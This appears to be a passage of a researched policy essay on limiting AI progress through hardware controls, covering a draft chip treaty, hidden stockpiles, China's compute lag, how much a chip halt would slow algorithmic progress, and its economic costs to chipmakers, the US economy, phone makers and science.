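The Iran deal also shows how one country's withdrawal can weaken an agreement. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran expanded its uranium enrichment. Within a few years, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb had fallen to weeks.

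### Hidden stockpiles

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Existing chips could spread too widely to find, and production could spread to fabs that nobody monitors. Barnett thinks both would be difficult to reverse. Chip owners might also learn to fool the monitoring, but governments could recover from that by switching the chips off and letting rivals' inspectors confirm it. Governments would then lose the benefits of using the chips.

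Barnett considers new production much easier to track than existing chips. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Governments that expect a treaty might also buy extra chips and hide them before it takes effect. Chinese companies similarly stockpiled memory before the US controls of December 2024.

Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because better ones soon make them obsolete. That is true while production continues, but a halt would keep old chips useful for longer and so make stockpiling more attractive.

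Governments could make hidden chips easier to find later by recording sales before they start negotiating. Belfield proposes a register that would give each chip a unique identifier and be checked by random audits. It would rely at first on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register wouldn't commit anyone to a cap. It would also need to include Huawei to be of much use in a treaty with China.

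### A state that refuses

A country without its own fabs would gain little by refusing to join the draft treaty, because members would stop selling it chips. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, the treaty would allow sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

Gwern was almost certain that governments would never bomb fabs to delay AI. The United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, though the danger was much clearer than the danger from AI. The Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 make his prediction less certain, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so the threat of force would do little to make either country comply with a cap or halt.

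Gwern also doubted that China would agree. He expected its government to put economic growth first, to distrust international agreements and to insist on developing as freely as the West had. Supporters of a moratorium reply that China is behind in chips, so a freeze would stop the United States from pulling further ahead. They add that the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can control. But a freeze would leave China with far less compute than the United States.

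If China alone refused to halt chip production, it would be the only country adding much compute, but it would start far behind. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about 25 years to equal the computing power of the chips Nvidia was expected to make in 2026 alone. Huawei would expand production in that time, but the other countries could restart theirs long before it caught up.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must reach consensus before inspecting a suspected secret site, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft would work better with the convention's rule.

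### The pull towards domestic chipmaking

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that US export controls made China invest more heavily in its own chip industry. He considers it inevitable that rivals will eventually have their own chip supply, after which the controls will stop working. He also points out that the controls began with a narrow range of products and within about two years had grown into a proposal to regulate large data centres around the world.

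Belfield replies that export controls already give China this incentive, and that Chinese self-sufficiency is years or even decades away. Forecasts for Chinese EUV machines support Belfield until the late 2030s, but Ball could well be right after that.

A treaty could weaken the incentive by letting China import chips it can't buy now. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which any country that regulated advanced AI to an agreed standard could import the best chips. A complete halt would remove that reward, because there would be no new chips to import. An agreement that allowed limited, monitored production would therefore be easier for China to accept.

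### Who would hold the controls

The draft treaty would give the United States and China great power over everyone else. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council and could amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. South Korea would lose much of its most important export industry.

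Taiwan would be in an even more difficult position. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors Taiwan admits although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that agency's board has 35 members, whereas the Executive Council would have only two, and one of them would be China, which claims Taiwan as its territory.

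Ball questions whether any group should have absolute control over AI development. He also warns that monitoring built into chips could become a way for governments to watch everything people do with AI. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They think narrow legal powers and oversight by several governments would reduce the risk of abuse.

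That is a reasonable answer for someone who expects a company to build superintelligence soon, but it doesn't explain why two governments should decide for everyone. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly. Giving votes to the main chipmaking countries would slow it down, but the treaty can't work without those countries, and they would have little reason to accept it unless they had a vote.

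## How much a hardware limit would slow AI

A developer can build a better model by using more chips or by getting more out of the same chips. A hardware limit acts directly on only the first of these. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = installed chips × algorithmic efficiency

Here chips are measured by their total computing power, so one fast new chip counts as several old ones. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a given capability takes than it did at some starting date. If training a model with that capability once took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and now takes 3 × 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled.

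### What a halt takes away

Suppose the world's chips triple in computing power every year and efficiency triples too. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If chip production stops, it still grows threefold. Two years of threefold growth equal one year of ninefold growth, so the halt cuts the pace by half. The faster algorithms improve, the less a halt matters:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth without a halt | Growth with a halt | Cut in pace |
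|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6× | 2× | 61% |
| 3× | 9× | 3× | 50% |
| 10× | 30× | 10× | 32% |
| 50× | 150× | 50× | 22% |

A halt might not slow the leading developers at first, because the top labs use a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A lab with a fifth of the chips could in principle increase its compute fivefold by outbidding everyone else, equal to about a year and a half of growth at the threefold annual rate.

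### Halting chips, or only the machines that make them

A ban on chipmaking machines leaves existing fabs running, so the stock of chips keeps growing by a roughly constant amount. If the stock tripled last year, two thirds of the chips are new, and the fabs can add that many again every year. Starting from 1, with efficiency tripling each year, effective compute would reach:

| | No limit | Chip output frozen | Halt | Halt, with 10% of chips failing a year |
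|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| After 2 years | 81 | 21 | 9 | 7.3 |
| After 3 years | 729 | 81 | 27 | 20 |

With output frozen, the world takes three years to get where it would otherwise have been in two. A complete halt doubles the time.

The 10% annual failure rate is only an illustration. At that rate, each year's failures would cancel out about five weeks of algorithmic progress, so wear would hardly matter in a short halt. After ten years, though, only about 35% of the chips would still work.

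A real ban on machines would probably do less than the table suggests. Fabs would still install the machines they had already received, and designers would still get more computing power out of each wafer. If chip supply kept growing normally for 18 months before the ban had any effect, the stock would grow fivefold in that time. A ban on lithography machines might take even longer to affect AI, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. Limits on memory-making equipment would reduce accelerator output sooner.

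### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. Google's supply is still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

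Epoch AI's *AI chip production* earlier estimated that the total stock of AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The November 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is 2.6-fold over one year, so the threefold rate in the examples is a little high. If chips grow 2.6-fold a year and efficiency grows tenfold, halting chip growth would cut the pace by 29% instead of 32%.

The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than its capacity for arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. A halt would also end that improvement.

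### The dispute over algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of 3 to 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 16 to 60 times.

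These estimates partly measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tracked the model that took the least compute to train at each level of capability. That includes progress by followers, who can train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. The follower's rate therefore matters most for a government trying to hold back a rival, and the frontier rate matters most for a worldwide halt.

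The data are also poor. Developers rarely say how much compute they used, and models soon score so well on each benchmark that the benchmark no longer helps compare them. Epoch AI describes a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than its own author estimated.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a fifth of what Grok 4 took. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since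 Kaplan said only "most".

Even so, 16,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do 10²⁶ operations in three months. The world already has far more chips than that, so halting production wouldn't prevent another training run of that size. It would affect research more, because research takes many experiments as well as the final training run.

### Algorithms need chips too

Some of the best methods work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than its predecessor for training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and about 26 times less for runs 30 times larger. The simple model leaves this out, because in it algorithms improve at the same rate however many chips there are.

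*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper discussed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, tries to measure this effect. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but that the same new methods would have raised it only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. That is 3.5-fold a year with growing compute and 1.9-fold a year with fixed compute.

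With those rates, the simple model predicts that a halt would have a much larger effect. With chips tripling, effective compute would normally grow about tenfold a year. A halt would reduce that to 1.9-fold, about a quarter of the original pace. The estimate is shaky because the experiments behind it used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. It also leaves out better data and reinforcement learning after initial training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

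Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that compute doesn't grow much in that time, so larger training runs would account for little of the progress they record. If he is right, algorithms would keep improving at close to the measured rate for some time after a halt. He has called on companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

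### Why the starting date matters so much

The AI Futures Project has a forecasting model that links algorithmic progress to the chips available for experiments. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026 one of the forecasters used the model to test what would happen if developers' compute stopped growing:

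| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping in 2027 delayed the automated coder by nine years, and stopping in 2029 delayed it by only one. The forecaster explained the longer delay roughly like this:

1. Ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. A hundred times as many programmers would raise it only two- or threefold.
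2. At the growth rates expected for each, experiments account for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without new chips, that growth falls to about 30% of normal.
3. Algorithmic progress slows gradually, because researchers keep the chips they already have. Over the first 12 years it averages about half its normal pace.
4. Growth in hardware, which normally provides about half of all progress, has stopped completely. Half of the remaining half is a quarter, so three years of progress takes 12.

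This reaches the same figure of a quarter as the calculation with scale-dependent algorithms, though by a different route. The delay then depends on how far away the milestone is:

delay = time remaining × (1 / share of pace left − 1)

At a quarter of the normal pace, a milestone three years away is delayed by nine years, and one a year away is delayed by three. Progress also keeps more of its normal pace after a later halt, because algorithmic progress hasn't had time to slow. In the 2029 run, the automated coder was 1.2 years away and took 2.2 years.

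In these runs, the leading developers' own compute stops growing. A halt in chip production wouldn't stop that growth immediately, because the developers could buy or rent chips from others.

### Has 2026 overtaken the forecast?

The runs used forecasts that are now out of date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update still used compute growth estimates from December 2025, and another forecaster thought investment in chips would be higher than in those estimates.

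A larger change followed in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

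They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. If they are right, a halt at the start of 2027 would resemble the 2029 run, because the milestone would be at most a year away. The halt would delay it by perhaps one year instead of nine. A halt that began in 2028 would come too late to delay the milestone, but it could still slow what came next. In the 2029 run, the halt lengthened the step from automated coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to about four.

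Whether AI caused the acceleration is disputed. In a recent LessWrong comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have got the same one-off boost at different times. METR had access to internal evidence that could help distinguish these explanations, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure.

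OpenAI's data are open to a similar dispute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well the company's models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error had fallen seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous years. But gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Solving that problem would have let it use two years of research and a backlog of compute at once.

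That explanation fits the numbers reasonably well. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, or roughly 0.07 in total. If OpenAI made all of that progress in the 15 months or so when it wasn't stuck, the same pace would have cut the error by about another 0.11 over the two years it lost. The new rate of 0.156 a year adds up to about 0.08 over the six months that gw describes, so catching up could account for all of that drop.

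Prediction error is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Error has now fallen suddenly, but broader capability indexes seem to show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

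If AI is taking over the research, chips also matter because the AI researchers run on them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. With a fixed stock of chips, that growth couldn't continue for long without taking capacity from customers. In the AI Futures Project's model, extra coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold without more compute for experiments. A halt might therefore slow automated research more than the one-year estimate suggests.

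### What China's lag can tell us

Chinese developers have had restricted access to the best chips since 2022, so their progress is the closest thing to a real test of how a hardware limit affects AI progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones and that China had roughly 12% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that in cybersecurity, the best model with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

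A seven-month lag can result from a large shortage of chips, because even a large shortage produces a short lag when the whole field is moving quickly. Suppose a Chinese lab has an eighth of its American rival's compute and equally good methods. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, the Chinese lab needs just over seven months to reach its rival's current level. At ninefold a year, it needs about 11 months.

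Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In November 2026 the Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. Developers may exaggerate such problems, but Moonshot's estimate at least shows how much it relies on rented chips.

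The experiment is messy partly because of those rented chips and partly because of smuggling, which supplied perhaps a third of China's compute. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips were running in at least two Chinese data centres. Removing a third of China's compute would add only about six weeks to its lag if effective compute grows 30-fold a year. The effect of even perfect enforcement would therefore be hard to detect from model releases, which come months apart.

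Because of distillation, Chinese models appear to lag American ones by less than the difference in chips alone would suggest. In November 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese AI development called it one factor among several. If a Chinese lab can cheaply copy much of what an American model does, its lag depends partly on how quickly it can copy.

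For this reason, China's experience is weak evidence about a worldwide halt, in which the leaders would have nobody to copy. It is more useful for judging whether chip controls can hold back a rival, and the evidence on that should soon improve. After the November rule on remote access, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If Chinese labs lose most of their rented chips and are still only seven months behind in 2028, copying and good engineering probably matter more to them than their number of chips.

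### Would progress jump when a limit ended?

Some critics of limits expect an "overhang", in which unused improvements build up during a limit and developers exploit them all at once when it ends. Anthropic raised a version of this concern in response to Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on limits to pretraining progress. According to Lorica, the company warned that labs held at such a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

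The size of the overhang would depend on what the limit stops. Suppose governments ban large training runs for three years but let companies keep making chips. If the number of chips triples each year, the world will have 27 times as many when the ban ends. Developers could use them immediately, along with three years of improvements in algorithms.

A halt in chip production leaves no such stockpile. Companies have the same chips on the last day of the halt as on the first, and fabs need time to make more. Even if the fabs could restart at four times their old output, the stock would grow somewhat faster than usual over the next year. It would end that year at less than four times its original size, compared with 81 times if there had been no halt.

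Better algorithms could still cause a smaller jump. If researchers found a method during the halt that worked best at large scale, they would get its full benefit only once new chips arrived. In Forethought's example, a method saves a factor of 3 at today's scale and might save a factor of 100 with more compute. OpenAI's progress in 2026 may be a small example of such a jump, if gw is right that the company lost two years.

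Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the limit gradually, for instance by letting chip output double each year from a low starting point. That would be easier with a limit on production than with a ban on training, because governments could control the supply of new chips much more easily than they could ration chips that companies already owned.

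## What hardware limits would cost and who would pay

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's sales were $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion to data centres. A worldwide halt in accelerator production would end most of those sales. A ban on selling lithography machines to China would hardly affect them, and a cap on output might raise Nvidia's profits. The table gives rough direct losses at each level of severity, without subtracting anyone's gains.

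| Limit | Direct loss | Who loses most | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter tool controls on China | At most about €9 billion a year for ASML | Toolmakers and Chinese fabs | Fairly firm, from company forecasts for 2026 |
| Accelerator output frozen at its 2026 level | About $100 billion of TSMC's sales in 2029 | AI developers and their customers | Weak, because it rests on a growth forecast |
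| Full halt | About $430 billion a year for Nvidia, and perhaps 1% of US GDP | Chipmakers, builders and shareholders | Firm for Nvidia's sales, rough for GDP |

### Tool controls on one country

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. In July, ASML forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for the year, so China's share would be about €9 billion. The MATCH Act would probably cost ASML less than that, because the act exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China, ASML also sells simpler machines there, and it would sell some of the banned machines elsewhere. The American toolmaker Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware.

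In a 2024 study, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured the effect of earlier US export controls. American companies whose Chinese customers came under the controls lost about $130 billion in combined stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing then fell. These companies also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or allied countries. The study covers many industries, so it can't show how much toolmakers alone lost.

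Dutch and Japanese toolmakers did well at first. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, while Chinese fabs stocked up on machines they could still buy. It fell to 33% in 2025, partly because sales elsewhere grew from 2024, when ASML's total sales were only about €28 billion. Tokyo Electron also made more than 40% of its sales in China in 2024.

Chinese toolmakers have gained the most. Naura, the largest, took in 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, 4.5 times as much as in the whole of 2020. Domestic companies' share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases more than tripled in three years. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. He has an interest in saying so. These figures support him to some extent, but they don't separate the effect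 of foreign controls from that of Chinese subsidies and purchasing rules.

Lost sales could also leave Western toolmakers with less money for research. ASML spent a little under €5 billion on research in 2025 and keeps about half its revenue as gross profit, so the gross profit on €9 billion of sales roughly covers its research. While AI companies are buying every chip they can get, sales to other customers can easily cover those research costs. Losing sales to China would hurt far more in a slump or during a worldwide halt.

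### A cap on yearly output

TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) put AI accelerators at a "high-teens percent" of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion. The company expected this revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year through 2029. At 57% a year, it would reach $35 billion in 2026 and $134 billion in 2029. Freezing accelerator output at its 2026 level would therefore cost TSMC about $100 billion of sales in 2029, less whatever it earned by selling the wafers to someone else. The forecast may be too low, since TSMC raised its forecast for total revenue growth in 2026 from close to 30% at the start of the year to about 44% by October, as 张 reports.

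A cap on chips might raise Nvidia's profits, because scarcity lets a seller charge more. Nvidia spends about $25 of every $100 in revenue on making its products. If a cap cut the number of chips it sold by 20% and buyers paid 25% more for each, Nvidia would still take in $100, but its costs would fall to $20 and its gross profit would rise from $75 to $80. AI developers would pay the higher prices and pass at least some of the increase on to their users.

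Anyone who already owned accelerators would gain too. By March 2026 rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old, as Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) describe in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. A company that rents out a million H100s at $2 an hour takes in $17.5 billion a year. If a cap doubled the price, the company would take in another $17.5 billion a year without buying more chips. The largest cloud companies would have a reason to lobby to keep the cap, and smugglers would earn more on every chip. Governments could recover part of the windfall by auctioning the right to buy new accelerators.

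### A full halt

Nvidia's data-centre sales would total about $430 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The goods it sold last quarter cost it about $29 billion, so at that pace the commitments would take more than three years to use up. Under a halt, either Nvidia would have to pay for parts it couldn't use, or its suppliers would have to release it from the commitments and absorb the loss.

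TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and during a halt it would have far more capacity than its remaining customers needed. Its chief executive said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and getting it into full production takes five to seven years. If TSMC and its suppliers cancelled projects during a two-year halt, they might need several more years to catch up. The limits would then slow AI for longer than the governments had planned.

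The least certain loss is the value of services that nobody could offer without the extra chips. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, and Chiam and colleagues think it would have added more with more compute. Lost revenue understates what users would lose, because people generally buy a service only if it's worth more to them than it costs.

### What it would do to the US economy

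The largest cloud companies were on course to spend about $646 billion on capital projects in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP, according to an Apollo Global Management estimate in Fortune (2026). Losing this spending wouldn't lower GDP by the full 2%, because GDP counts only what a country produces at home. If an American company imports a $40,000 accelerator from Taiwan, investment rises by $40,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP doesn't change.

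Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary enormously, mostly because economists treat imports differently:

- Economists at the Federal Reserve Board counted software, data centres, power equipment and computers. They found that AI added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports. Imported computers and parts had subtracted 0.45 points.
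- In the third quarter, when the economy grew at 4.3% according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, imports of AI-related equipment roughly cancelled out investment in computers and software. That calculation, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), leaves out the construction of data centres.
- Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes half of the growth in the year to mid-2026 to technology investment, without subtracting imports.
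- Apollo's chief economist puts AI's contribution to recent growth at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).
- For 2025, Goldman Sachs' chief economist put it at "basically zero", Gizmodo reports, while the Harvard economist Jason Furman had linked 92% of growth in the first half of that year to computing equipment and software.

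The Federal Reserve figure is probably the best guide, since it includes construction and allows for imports. But it measures a contribution to growth, and spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If a cap held AI spending flat, the economy would grow about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. A halt would make spending fall, mostly within a year or two. If half of the $646 billion goes on imports, the lost domestic spending would be most of the other half, which is about 1% of GDP. This estimate is rough, because some of the money goes on data centres abroad and the builders and electricians would eventually find other work.

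Falling share prices might do more harm than the lost spending. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 in the second half of the year would have been enough to keep wealth flat. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, made up about a third of the index in early 2026, so a 20% fall in their shares would lower it by almost 7%. A halt would probably make their shares fall by much more than 20%, and combined with the lost spending, this could easily cause a recession.

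A limit on accelerators would benefit some Americans. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres crowded it out, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, adds that construction of other business buildings has been falling since early 2025, partly because companies can't find workers. Prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. A limit would relieve these pressures, though a family that had just lost its income or savings still wouldn't be able to buy a house.

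### Phones, cars and science

How much other chip users would gain or lose depends on how much their chips share factories with AI accelerators. In 2025, accelerators used most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging but, by Epoch AI's estimates, only about a tenth of its advanced processor wafers.

The separation is disappearing on the newest processes. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Their estimates cover only 3 nm and include the ordinary processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators, so the change since 2025 is smaller than it appears. The change still makes the phone industry the most likely to benefit from a limit on accelerators. By their figures, moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones to Nvidia would produce about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators,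 or six per wafer. The same wafer could hold about 470 working phone processors of 1.2 cm², so each Rubin that Nvidia didn't make would free enough silicon for more than 70 phone processors.

Phone makers would probably benefit even more from cheaper memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that it makes up about 9% of 2026 memory demand, measured in bits. If memory makers used that capacity for ordinary memory instead, they could produce extra bits equal to about 26% of total demand. Converting the production lines would take time, but prices would almost certainly fall. Much of the gain to phone and PC buyers would come at the expense of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

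Carmakers would gain from the cheaper memory but would have little use for the wafers, because most of their other chips come from older processes. TSMC already reports weak demand for many of those processes. A worldwide limit on lithography machines, by contrast, would hurt both phone makers and carmakers.

Hardware limits would hurt scientists more than phone makers, because weather models, medical imaging and physics simulations often run on the same accelerators as AI. Under a halt, universities would have to compete with AI companies for an ageing stock of chips. A cap could reserve some chips for science, but someone would have to check that AI labs weren't using them.

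### Are there cheaper ways to slow AI?

The earlier examples give a rough estimate of what a halt would cost. If AI methods keep improving threefold a year, two years without new chips would delay AI by one year. If the halt costs 1% of US GDP a year, the United States would lose about $650 billion over those two years, not counting falls in share prices, lost services or the damage in Taiwan and South Korea.

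In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof thinks governments could do much better by limiting the compute that AI companies use for research. He proposes a yearly cap for each company, a tax that rises as the company approaches it, and a separate limit on single training runs. Companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers. In a footnote, he dismisses limits on fabs and chipmaking machines because their collateral damage "would be overwhelming".

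He gives no estimate of that damage, which would vary widely between limits. His description seems fair for a worldwide ban on lithography machines, but not for a cap on HBM, which has few other users. He is right that any hardware limit affects useful services as well as research. A lab that had to give up half of its research compute could sell the spare capacity to customers, whereas a lab that can't buy new chips has to choose between research and serving customers.

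A cap on research compute would have to be severe to slow research much, though. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that ten times the compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, halving the compute would cut research effort by only about a quarter. To cut research effort in half, a cap would have to remove more than four fifths of the compute.

It would also be much easier to evade. Inspectors would have to rely largely on a company's own records, and felipecalerof acknowledges that a company could label research as customer service or split itself into several firms. Caps on individual companies would restrain the leaders while others caught up. One country with strong regulators might be able to manage these problems, but they would be much worse between the United States and China, where counting memory stacks and packages may be worth the extra cost.

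Token taxes, which charge for each piece of text a model processes, would do less to slow research because they act only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that funds it. A flat tax would also charge the same for a weak model that helps an office worker as for a powerful one that replaces her. felipecalerof prefers a tax that rises with a model's capability, and only as a way to slow job losses. If the tax were too high, companies would switch to free downloadable models. He rejects a moratorium on data centres because it would harm specialised science tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A chip halt would harm these tools too.

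AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a narrower rule that would cap the capability of the models companies may use to automate their own AI research. The cap could rise over time. This rule would not restrict chipmakers or most users, so it might be the cheapest of these measures if it worked. Enforcing it would require monitoring what researchers do inside the labs.

### Costs against claimed benefits

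Campaigners for a complete halt concede that it would cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. They accept this because they think that superintelligence could kill everyone and that a halt would give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to agree on rules. They also argue that waiting makes a halt more expensive, and the growth in Nvidia's supply commitments supports this.

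US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4,400 trillion. A halt that cost the country $2 trillion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of all of them dying by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,200. Multiplying a figure meant for small individual risks by a whole population is questionable, but a much lower value per life would still give a small threshold.

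Delay could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. That is the same number of expected deaths as a 1 in 13,000 chance of all 8 billion people dying.

For people who think the risk of extinction is substantial, whether a halt would lower that risk matters much more than whether it costs $1 trillion or $3 trillion. If a halt only delayed the same danger by a year, or moved chipmaking to fabs that nobody inspects, it would add very little safety for the money. Supporters would also have to persuade Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which would lose a far larger share of their income than most of the countries a halt is meant to protect.
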